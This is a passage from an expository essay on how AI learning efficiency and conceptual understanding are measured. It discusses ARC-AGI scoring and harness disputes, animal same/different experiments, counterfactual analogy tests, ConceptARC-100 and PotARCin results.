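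Chollet's practical advice was to compare systems that have similar priors, fix a level of skill that all of them can reach, and see which gets there with the least experience. Harlow's method was similar, except that he fixed the experience at one trial and measured the skill.

### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

The ARC puzzles follow part of this advice. They give only a few examples of each rule and require no knowledge beyond what children acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that small collections can be counted. The testers also keep some puzzles secret. The score is still plain accuracy, so it reflects efficiency only in that each puzzle gives few examples.

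The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%, from a method that trains a network further on the examples in each test puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

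A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The best competition entry that year solved 24%. Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at a cost of 81 cents per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised that score to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, by putting the model in a loop that repeatedly checked and revised its answers.

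A system can learn efficiently and still score low. A program called CompressARC solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set with a network of only 76,000 weights. The network starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. Its designers built some knowledge of grids into its structure, but it learns from close to the minimum possible experience. By Chollet's ratio, it might rank above a large model that scores much higher.

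Large models' scores became harder to interpret for the reason Chollet had given in 2019. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, his team noticed that its reasoning referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses the same colours for these digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, though they can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped.

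The puzzles are also easy to practise. A developer can have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of these, most secret puzzles would be fairly similar to one the model had already seen.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and selecting a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts.

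Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so a new player has to find them out by trying things. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one public game in which the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching a marker rotates the symbol, every move uses energy, and each refuelling station works only once.

Games have at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players would gain no advantage from knowing that green means "go". They also tested whether any two games were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

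Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten completed. ARC Prize has made 25 games public for demonstration and withholds two sets of 55 each. The "semi-private" set is for testing commercial models through their providers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the fully private set is for competitions. The private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and use different mechanics.

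### How the score works

Each level has a human baseline $h$, the number of actions taken by the median player among those who completed it on a first attempt. When there is an even number of players, the slower of the middle two counts. If the AI system takes $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A system that takes 40 actions where the human baseline is 20 therefore gets $(20/40)^2 = 25\%$ for that level, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises players that try things at random until something works. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115% as the maximum.)

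Later levels count for more. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If a player completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}, \; \frac{1 S_1 + 2 S_2 + \dots + k S_k}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}\right).$$

In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. A system that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores $10/21$, or 48%, and playing those four levels faster would not raise this. A system that completes all six levels, matching the baseline on the first five but taking twice as many actions on the last, scores $(15 + 6 \times 0.25)/21$, or 79%. Playing the first five fast enough to score 115% on each would raise this to 89%. No game can score above 100%, and the final result is the average over all games.

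To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a system that finished at the limit would get only 4% for the level. But a system stopped on level 3 loses its chance at the later levels, which carry more weight, so the rule could have a larger effect on the score of a system that starts slowly.

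The action count includes both learning how a game works and playing it. Suppose a level takes at least 15 actions for someone who knows the rules. If a person finishes in 20 and a system in 25, the person has spent 5 actions on exploration and the system 10. The system needed twice as much experience, yet it scores 64%. The measure is therefore less sensitive on levels with long solutions to differences in learning.

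### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. On 3 September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% in one *harness* and 99.9% in another. A harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and what it carries from one step to the next.

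The results varied with the amount of reasoning that Astra was set to do before each move, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Provider Adapter harness at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models either fail to work out a game or play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in the games they finished.

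The human baseline is more demanding than a typical person's performance. It leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, and a game can qualify even if eight of its ten testers never finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. But ARC Prize paid testers for each game they completed, not for saving moves, and gave them about 20 minutes per game, so they had little reason to think long before pressing a key.

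At least one later article, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026), from the Brazilian technology site TecStudio, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. A news report is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own published results, and a gain of a tenth of a point would add little.

### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize measured both of Astra's scores on the same set of games. In the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface, and between moves it keeps only the visible notes it has written. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its private reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read. When the record of a game gets too long, the adapter *compacts* it, replacing the earlier part with a shorter version.

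OpenAI had argued for this change in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how the official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 42 grids of 4,096 cells each.

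Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its history was compacted, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way and that ChatGPT uses the same settings. A model could therefore score low in the official harness because unfamiliar settings hold it back, not because it is unable to learn.

ARC Prize chose a minimal harness because of its early tests. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a specially built harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a specially built harness can contain its designers' solution to the games they knew, in which case the score partly measures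 the designers' intelligence.

That argument is weak against the Provider Adapter, since retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no strategy for these games. ARC Prize says it keeps the Standard harness for a different reason, to allow direct comparison between companies' models. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores.

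The Provider Adapter seems the fairer test of how quickly a system learns. Harlow would have learned little about his monkeys if they had forgotten their reasons for each choice before making the next one, and the people who set the human baseline kept their memories throughout. The Standard harness also requires the model to write down everything important in its notes. Astra wrote unusually precise notes in its own shorthand, but it still lost more than a third of the available score.

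TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by Sol, an earlier model, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large increase in less than two months.

Other harnesses change the scores even more. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which the model writes its theory of the game as a computer program. Schema checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a plan, and carries out the plan one move at a time. If a move has an unexpected result, Schema stops and the model revises its program.

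On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and two settings of GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the official basic harness, and between 86.1% and 99.2% in Schema. With ordinary programming tools, which let them keep notes and run code, they scored between 45.4% and 62.3%.

Removing parts of Schema lowered its score on the ten public games that take people the most actions. Using Opus 4.8, the full version scored 72.9%. It scored 52.4% without the step that stops a plan after a surprise, and 58.8% when the model had to describe its theory in prose instead of code. In one game, the version without the stopping step continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction. It had assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, went back to an empty one and ran out of energy.

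The researchers ran these tests themselves, on games that ARC Prize considers too easy and too exposed to measure progress. Even so, the same models' scores rose from about 1–20% to 86–99%, so the original low scores were poor evidence of what those models could learn. In the terms used earlier, performance fell well short of competence, at least if competence includes what a model can do with good tools. It is less clear how much credit the model alone deserves, because Schema's designers had already decided that the model should form a theory, test it and plan ahead.

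### Thinking costs no actions

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves that can affect the game. Between actions, a system may reason at length, write code and simulate thousands of possible moves without lowering its score. Schema's search relies on this. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

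Leaving out computation makes sense if the question is how much experience a learner needs. Harlow didn't measure how long his monkeys spent thinking, either. In many real situations, mistakes do more harm than long computation, so a robot that learns to use a new machine in 20 attempts is preferable to one that needs 200, even if it calculates for an hour first. But a low action count doesn't show that the system learned as easily as a person would.

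The cost of the tests gives some idea of the difference. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. These prices don't measure computation, and prices for AI models can fall quickly. The 62.7% run cost more, at $26,098, so better memory saved money as well as actions.

### Practising the format

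The scoring rule also ignores what a system did before the test. In Chollet's formula, priors and experience both reduce the score, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only experience during the game. Its unfamiliar games are meant to keep priors comparable. ARC Prize wants its official results to cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but it cannot directly check this for a commercial model. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, as developers could with the earlier puzzles.

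The private games offer some protection because their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games, so memorised solutions would be useless. Training on the format could still teach a model general habits, such as pressing every key once, watching which object moves and looking for a target shape.

Whether this undermines the result depends on what the result is claimed to show. Harlow's monkeys had also practised their format, hundreds of times by the end, and their success on the second trial was evidence of learning to learn because it came from that practice. If Astra had trained on thousands of such games and then mastered new ones in a few moves, it would likewise have learned to learn games of this kind. But this would not show that it could learn other things as quickly, and it would be a mistake to compare it with a person who had no preparation.

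Astra's score also doesn't show where its speed came from. Harlow tested the same animals repeatedly as they worked through more problems, while ARC Prize tested a finished model at a single unknown value of $n$. The rise in score from GPT-5.4 to Astra doesn't isolate the effect of $n$, because OpenAI changed much more between those models than the number of games they had played.

### One format among many

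Astra's score of 99.9% means it completed essentially every level of all 55 games, since missing only the last level of one ten-level game would have cut the average by about 0.3 points. If the games were a random sample of those the designers might have made, the bound given earlier would put Astra's failure rate on such games below about 5%. But one studio made them all under one set of design rules, so the bound doesn't apply to other kinds of learning.

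ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format". Unlike in much of the real world, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and there is always a definite way to win. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra meets this definition.

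DiG-bench provides a little evidence from another format. It consists of text games in which the player has to discover hidden rules, for example by submitting strings of letters and finding out whether each one obeys the rule. The player then has to classify new strings and loses a life for each mistake. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra, at its maximum setting, won 19 of the 21 public games in a basic harness and all 21 with Schema. At the medium setting, it won 11 games and lost 96 lives in the basic harness, compared with 19 wins and 34 lives lost with Schema. Astra's ability to discover rules is therefore not confined to coloured grids, although these games are also deterministic puzzles with a definite answer.

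## Testing one concept through many instances and many uses

To find out whether a system has a concept, a tester can keep the concept fixed and change everything else. For "inside", the items would vary the objects, the containers and what the solver has to do with them. A shortcut relies on something that happens to accompany the concept, such as the colour of the container, so it should fail on at least some of these items. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, propose building whole test suites this way, by listing the concepts a system should have and then writing varied questions about each one.

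Such a suite isn't a random sample of the tasks a system trained on, so the $3/n$ bound on the failure rate doesn't apply. The testers give up a reliable estimate of the average failure rate, but they are more likely to catch shortcuts that a random sample would rarely expose.

### Same and different pictures

Psychologists have tested animals on "same" and "different" for decades. *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (Katz, Wright and Bodily, 2007) describes a procedure used with rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons. The animal sees two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. It earns a reward by touching or pecking the lower picture if the two pictures are the same, or the rectangle if they differ. Each session has 50 "same" trials and 50 "different" trials.

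An animal could do well at this by memorising the displays, because eight pictures make only 64 ordered pairs, 8 matching and 56 not. The test for the concept therefore uses new pictures, and Katz and colleagues set three conditions for it. The new pictures must not resemble the training pictures, or the animal could respond to the resemblance. They should not be repeated, because animals quickly learn the right response to a repeated picture. The animal must also be as accurate with new pictures as with old ones. If it scores 90% on old pictures and 70% on new ones, when guessing would give 50%, it may be using the concept on only some trials, or not at all.

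The experimenters also varied the number of training pictures, starting with 8 and increasing in stages to 128 for the monkeys and 1,024 for the pigeons. According to Wright Lab's *Monkey & Pigeon Same/Different Abstract-Concept Learning*, accuracy on new pictures rose with the size of the training set until it equalled accuracy on the old ones. *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* reports that magpies, Clark's nutcrackers and both kinds of monkey reached this point with 128 pictures, while pigeons did less well. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that the nutcrackers showed some transfer after just eight pictures, unlike the monkeys and pigeons. The magpies also showed some. The nutcrackers' accuracy on new pictures rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training pictures, so each doubling of the set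 raised it by about the same amount.

If the experimenters had stopped at eight pictures, they might have concluded that monkeys and pigeons can't learn the concept. Similarly, transformers trained on linear regression memorised a small set of training tasks but learned a general method from a large one. For the animals, though, the variety came from different items within a single task.

The size of the starting set also matters. In *Abstract-Concept Learning Carryover Effects from the Initial Training Set*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues (2009) started three groups of pigeons on 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The group that started on 32 learned as quickly as an earlier group that had started on 8, and did better on new pictures.

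### Overall variety as a cue

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, object that an animal could pass these tests without a concept of sameness, by judging how varied the display looks as a whole. One measure of variety is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the display's items that are of kind $i$. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits and sixteen different ones have 4. Two identical icons also have 0, but two different ones have only 1.

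Many experiments used displays of sixteen icons. An animal that answered "different" whenever a display's entropy exceeded 2 bits would get all of those right, including displays of new icons, but it would call every pair "same". Katz and colleagues describe similar behavior in pigeons. When experimenters reduced the displays from sixteen icons to two, the birds fell to chance in one study and answered "same" in another.

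Penn and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Fagot and colleagues with two baboons and two people. The subjects saw a sample display of sixteen icons, either all alike or all different, and had to choose another display of the same type. Both species learned the task and carried it over to new icons. When the sample had only two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they differed. Using fewer icons does not change the concept, but it cuts the entropy of a "different" sample from 4 bits to 1, so the baboons' results are what one would expect if they were relying on variety. Zhu, Hochmann and colleagues, in *Representations of Entropy and of the Relations Same and Different Early in Human Development*, also note that training on sixteen-item displays does not transfer to two-item displays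 in non-human species.

But entropy can't explain all of the birds' responses. *Avian Visual Cognition* describes tests in which the icons appeared one after another. With four kinds of icon, the birds were more likely to respond "different" to an order such as abcdabcdabcdabcd than to aaaabbbbccccdddd, although both have an entropy of 2 bits. The birds may have been responding to the number of changes from one icon to the next, which is also a perceptual cue.

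Katz and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using only two pictures. Penn and colleagues reply that a pair of different pictures still has more variety than a pair of identical ones, so an animal only has to detect whether there is any variety. But it is almost impossible to distinguish that rule from the concept by showing more pairs, because two pictures have no variety exactly when they are the same.

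A test can still examine what else the animal can do with the concept. Penn and colleagues want evidence that "same" in one task is related to "same" in another. They cite an experiment in which Bovet and Vauclair taught baboons to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. The baboons then had to treat two objects as the same if both were food or both were not. They needed an average of 14,576 further trials before they were right on 80% of new pairs, which suggests that their earlier training on "same" helped very little.

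Still, the baboons eventually learned it, even for pairs they had not seen before. Katz and colleagues think species may differ mainly in how quickly they learn new abstract concepts, whereas Penn and colleagues think only humans have a general concept of sameness. Song et al. (2024), in *Stimulus dependent emergence of understanding the same different concept in budgerigars*, say the theoretical issues are still debated.

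A shortcut can also look like an understanding of analogies, as it did with a chimpanzee named Sarah. She had completed analogies between shapes, for example by matching a blue triangle that shrinks with a yellow crescent that shrinks. Penn and colleagues recount that when Oden and colleagues later varied the changes more systematically, they found that Sarah was tracking how many features changed, not which ones. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill.

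### Changing the familiar setting

A *counterfactual test* keeps the rule but changes a background fact that the solver could take for granted, whereas new pictures change the objects in a test. For example, 38 + 25 is 63 in ordinary arithmetic but 64 in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands carrying can adjust, but a system that mostly remembers sums from its training will tend to answer 63. The flipped labels described earlier, with good film reviews marked "negative", are another counterfactual test.

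The best-known dispute over such tests concerns letter-string analogies. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? The usual answer is *ijkm*, because the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved many problems of this type about as well as people. But a language model's training text contains the alphabet many times, along with many puzzles based on it, so the model might do well without a general idea of "next".

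Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this in 2024 by giving people and models a shuffled alphabet. Suppose the new order begins *k, r, a, t, m, b*. If *krat* changes to *kram*, then *ratm* should change to *ratb*, because *b* now follows *m*. A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer *ratn*. Lewis and Mitchell found that people still did well with shuffled alphabets, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got much worse. They concluded that the models' analogical reasoning was less general than people's.

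Webb and his colleagues replied that the models had identified the relation between the strings but failed at a supporting skill, counting positions. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to locate a letter in the list and count forward from it, which language models of the time did badly. With the ordinary alphabet, they could rely on memory instead. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it did far better on the shuffled problems.

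The reply is plausible for problems that skip several letters, because those require careful counting, but it is less convincing for the simplest problems. Finding the item after *m* in a list printed in the prompt is close to understanding "next", and people had to do it too. Testers can separate the two explanations by asking directly which letter follows *m* in the new alphabet. If a model answers correctly but still fails the analogy, counting is not the main problem.

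The success with code is good evidence that GPT-4 could represent the rule, because the model still had to specify what the program should count. It is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone, as are results obtained with harnesses in ARC-AGI-3. All three models in Lewis and Mitchell's comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so their failures don't show what current models can do.

### Puzzles grouped by concept

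Odouard and Mitchell first tried their method on RAVEN, a large collection of computer-generated puzzles modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three arrangement of figures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses from eight answers. RAVEN was already known to allow a shortcut. Its designers made each wrong answer by changing a feature of the right one, so the right answer was usually the one with the most common shape, size and colour among the eight. Networks that saw only the answers scored over 90%.

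Odouard and Mitchell chose two networks that scored each answer separately and so couldn't use this shortcut. They then wrote new puzzles by hand for "sameness" and "progression", two concepts that appeared in the training puzzles.

| Test | Network SCL | Network MRNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary RAVEN puzzles | 89% | 73% |
| 210 new puzzles on sameness | 62% | 49% |
| 80 new puzzles on progression | 68% | 44% |

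Both networks solved a puzzle in which the colour stayed the same along each row, but failed one in which each figure's inner shape matched its outer shape. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so the networks had learned something about sameness, but what they learned did not cover all the forms the concept could take. Odouard and Mitchell thought people would find the new puzzles fairly easy, but did not test this.

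In 2023 Odouard, Mitchell and Arseny Moskvichev applied the method to ARC-style puzzles and produced ConceptARC. It covers 16 concepts, with ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids per puzzle. The puzzles for each concept have different rules that all depend on that concept. For example, in their earlier work on "top and bottom", Odouard and Mitchell started from an original ARC puzzle in which the answer is the colour of the topmost stripe. In one of their variations the answer is the topmost object, and in another the solver must move an object below a stripe. A solver that had learned only to copy the colour of the first row would pass the original puzzle and fail the variations.

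Half of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", describe which objects matter, and the other half, such as "clean up" and "count", describe what to do with them. ConceptARC has only 30 test grids per concept, so its score for each concept is rough. It has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it.

### A hundred puzzles per concept

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a much larger version, ConceptARC-100, with 1,600 new tasks, a hundred for each of the same 16 concepts. A program builds each task from a layout, a selector that picks out some of the objects, and an action. For example, the layout might be a yellow rectangle with red markers around it, and recolouring the objects inside the rectangle gives a task for "inside and outside". Keeping the same action but selecting the objects above something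 gives a task for "above and below".

Each task has three demonstrations and ten test items. Reviewers checked all the tasks by hand and found that 6.2% had an inconsistent or ambiguous rule, which Mondorf and colleagues then corrected. In a second check, reviewers judged 99.75% of the tasks valid. An annotator who did not know the intended concepts identified them correctly 96.75% of the time.

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best, answering 63.5% of single items correctly. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 58.0% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.4%. The older Qwen3-32B scored only 10.5%, though it is larger than Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models, so these scores do not show what the strongest systems can do.

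Results varied greatly between concepts, and between the old and new puzzles for the same concept. These are Qwen3.5-27B's scores on some of them:

| Concept | Original ConceptARC | ConceptARC-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Extend to boundary | 94.4% | 80.7% |
| Above and below | 93.3% | 73.4% |
| Order | 73.3% | 40.3% |
| Same and different | 95.6% | 36.3% |
| Count | 91.1% | 33.3% |
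| All 16 concepts | 86.7% | 63.5% |

The new tasks on "order", "same and different" and "count" were the hardest for this model. They often require comparing several objects by height, shape or internal structure, whereas "center" depends mostly on position. But on the original puzzles, "count" and "same and different" were among the model's better concepts. A tester who used only those puzzles would have concluded that the model could count, which the new tasks put in doubt.

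One explanation is that the model had seen the original puzzles in training. Mondorf and colleagues suspect this, because they judged their own tasks to be no harder than the originals. Another is that the two suites test different things under the same name. The original puzzles usually show a count as a separate bar, while the new ones draw it as coloured stripes over the input grid. A model could count correctly and still put the stripes in the wrong place. A score for "count" therefore measures only the forms of counting that the testers thought of, even when there are a hundred of them.

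Ten test items per task also show how consistently a model applies a rule. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one item in 93.2% of tasks, but all ten in only 23.2%. In 70% of tasks, then, it got some items right and others wrong.

Those two percentages would be equal if, on every task, the model either knew the rule and applied it without error or got nothing right. If its successes fell at random across all the items, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of tasks, since $0.635^{10} \approx 0.01$. The actual result is between these two cases. A model may have found a rule that works for only some of the items, as in the example of sorting and reversing lists. It may also have the right rule but make occasional slips in writing out the grid. A model that knew every rule but made a slip in one of every ten grids, on average, would get all ten items right in only 35% of tasks. The strict score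 can't distinguish between these causes. Faulty puzzles probably explain little of the gap, since for 68.9% of tasks at least one of the models had a correct answer to all ten items.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained two small networks from scratch on the demonstrations of all 1,600 tasks. The better one, with 18 million weights, solved 17.6% of the test items and got all ten right in 2% of tasks. When they gave it 24 demonstrations per task instead of three, it solved 77.4% of the items and got all ten right in 58.3% of tasks. As with the pigeons, more varied examples greatly improved performance on new cases. The results with 24 demonstrations aren't comparable with the language models' scores, because those models had only three demonstrations of each task.

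### Five uses of one rule

ConceptARC varies the puzzles, but the solver always produces an output grid. PotARCin, published in September 2026, keeps each puzzle's rule fixed and varies what the solver has to do with it. Beger and colleagues based it on the work on potemkin understanding described earlier, where models could define a concept but then failed to use it.

After seeing the demonstrations, the model has to use the rule in five ways. The middle-colour puzzle, in which the output is the colour of the middle cell in a row, can illustrate them:

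- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule on any suitable grid, here one that returns the middle cell.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule. The row 5, 2, 7 with the output 5 does not.
- **Constrained generation:** make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule without changing too much of it, for example by changing that output from 5 to 2.
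- **Inversion:** given an output, find an input that would produce it, such as any row with 2 in the middle.

A system that had learned Claude Sonnet 4's rule for this puzzle, "return the second smallest code number", would accept the wrong pair in the second of these tests.

Computer programs do all the scoring. For each puzzle, a *generator* makes new valid pairs and a *verifier* works out the correct output for any input. Beger and colleagues ran each of the five tests in a new session, so the model saw the demonstrations again but not its previous answers. They used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, ran everything twice, and counted a puzzle as passed only if the model passed all five tests.

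The last column of this table is the *independence baseline*, explained below.

| Model | Ordinary test grid | Weakest single use | All five uses | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 75.9% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 63.5% | 38.6% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 42.4% | 20.6% | 8.1% |

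Definition and classification were the hardest uses and inversion was the easiest, but the tests are not equally strict, because a program has to be right on hundreds of grids while inversion requires only one correct input. When models could make up their own examples, they also tended to choose the simplest valid ones, which would hide any trouble with harder ones.

### How much five passes should lower a score

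The drop from 63–89% on ordinary grids to 21–58% on all five uses looks dramatic, but requiring five passes lowers anyone's score. The independence baseline is the rate we would expect if success at one use had no connection with success at another. It is the product of the five separate success rates, which for GPT-5.4 is

$$0.736 \times 0.838 \times 0.772 \times 0.840 \times 0.851 = 0.340.$$

At the other extreme, if the model failed the same puzzles at every use, it would pass all five uses 73.6% of the time, which is its pass rate on the weakest use. GPT-5.4's actual rate of 46.6% is between the two extremes. Every model was above its baseline, as expected when some puzzles are easier than others.

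Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Kimi K2.5 at each of the five uses, but the two models passed all five on the same puzzle about equally often, because Kimi's failures were more concentrated on particular puzzles. An ordinary ARC score, on which Claude leads by 24 points, would not show this.

To show that varied uses reveal something new, testers also need to compare them with repeating a single use. Beger and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed all five uses. Testing five different uses once each revealed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a typical single use five times revealed one in 20.2%. The difference of about 5 points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1 to 10.5 points). But when they left out constrained generation, on which the model was especially erratic, the rates were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.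 So there is only weak evidence that varied uses reveal failures that repetition would miss, and it comes from one model and 20 puzzles.

Beger and colleagues also used the same 20 puzzles, chosen to exclude trivial rules such as a single rotation, for a *resampling test*. They drew ten new sets of tests for each puzzle. GPT-5.4 had previously passed all five uses on every one of these puzzles, but it failed at least one of the new sets on 15 of them. On average, it passed all five uses in 70% of the new sets.

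Part of that fall is a selection effect. A model that passes a puzzle 70% of the time will sometimes get onto a list of passed puzzles by luck, then do worse when retested. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one full run and 188 in the other, but only 146 in both. Its programs were much more stable than its other answers. Beger and colleagues checked them on up to 10,000 additional grids, and no program that had passed earlier failed.

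### Contradicting a correct program

Beger and colleagues report that models often contradict a rule they have correctly stated as a program. They took the programs that were right on a puzzle's demonstrations and test grid, and compared them with the model's answers in other uses of the rule. When those answers were wrong, the program agreed with them only 21.1% of the time.

The 21.1% agreement rate mostly confirms that the answers were wrong, since a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. A more useful measure, which we can calculate from the published counts, is how often the models gave wrong answers after writing a correct program. Together, the five models misjudged 7% of the candidate pairs in classification, failed 16% of the time when making up a new pair, and failed 10% of the time at inversion. These errors show a real inconsistency, but the models could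 usually use the rules.

Each answer also came from a separate session in which the model couldn't see its program. It had to infer the rule again each time, so an apparent contradiction may be a failure to find the same rule twice. Letting the model keep its program while it answered the other questions would show whether it could apply a rule it already had.

### New puzzles and disputed answers

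The models may have trained on the public ARC puzzles, as Anthropic has reported for Claude Opus 4.6, so Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new ones, called P-ARC. Ordinary scores on these ranged from 17% to 64%, but the models passed all five uses on only 1% to 8% of the puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on both measures, with 64% and 8%. Even when a model had written a correct program for a new puzzle, it misjudged 19% of the candidate pairs, failed to make a valid new pair 40% of the time, and failed at inversion 30% of the time. The last two figures rest on only 128 cases each.

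Some apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers, because a few demonstrations are compatible with many rules and the verifier accepts only one. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has a single grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. One existing generator extends this to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. That fits the demonstrations, but a solver would have little reason to guess it. PotARCin therefore uses generators that stay close to the original examples. When Beger and colleagues instead scored the models' programs on the broader versions, about 3% passed.

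The problem is most serious in classification. Models had the most trouble rejecting candidate pairs that were mistakes made by people, which often come from a related but different reading of the rule. On P-ARC, models accepted between 47% and 71% of these pairs. Some of them may fit the demonstrations as well as the intended answer does, and accepting those would not show that a model lacks the concept. Classification scores on P-ARC were low in any case. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% and MiniMax M2.5 scored 14%, while answering "invalid" every time would have scored 16%.

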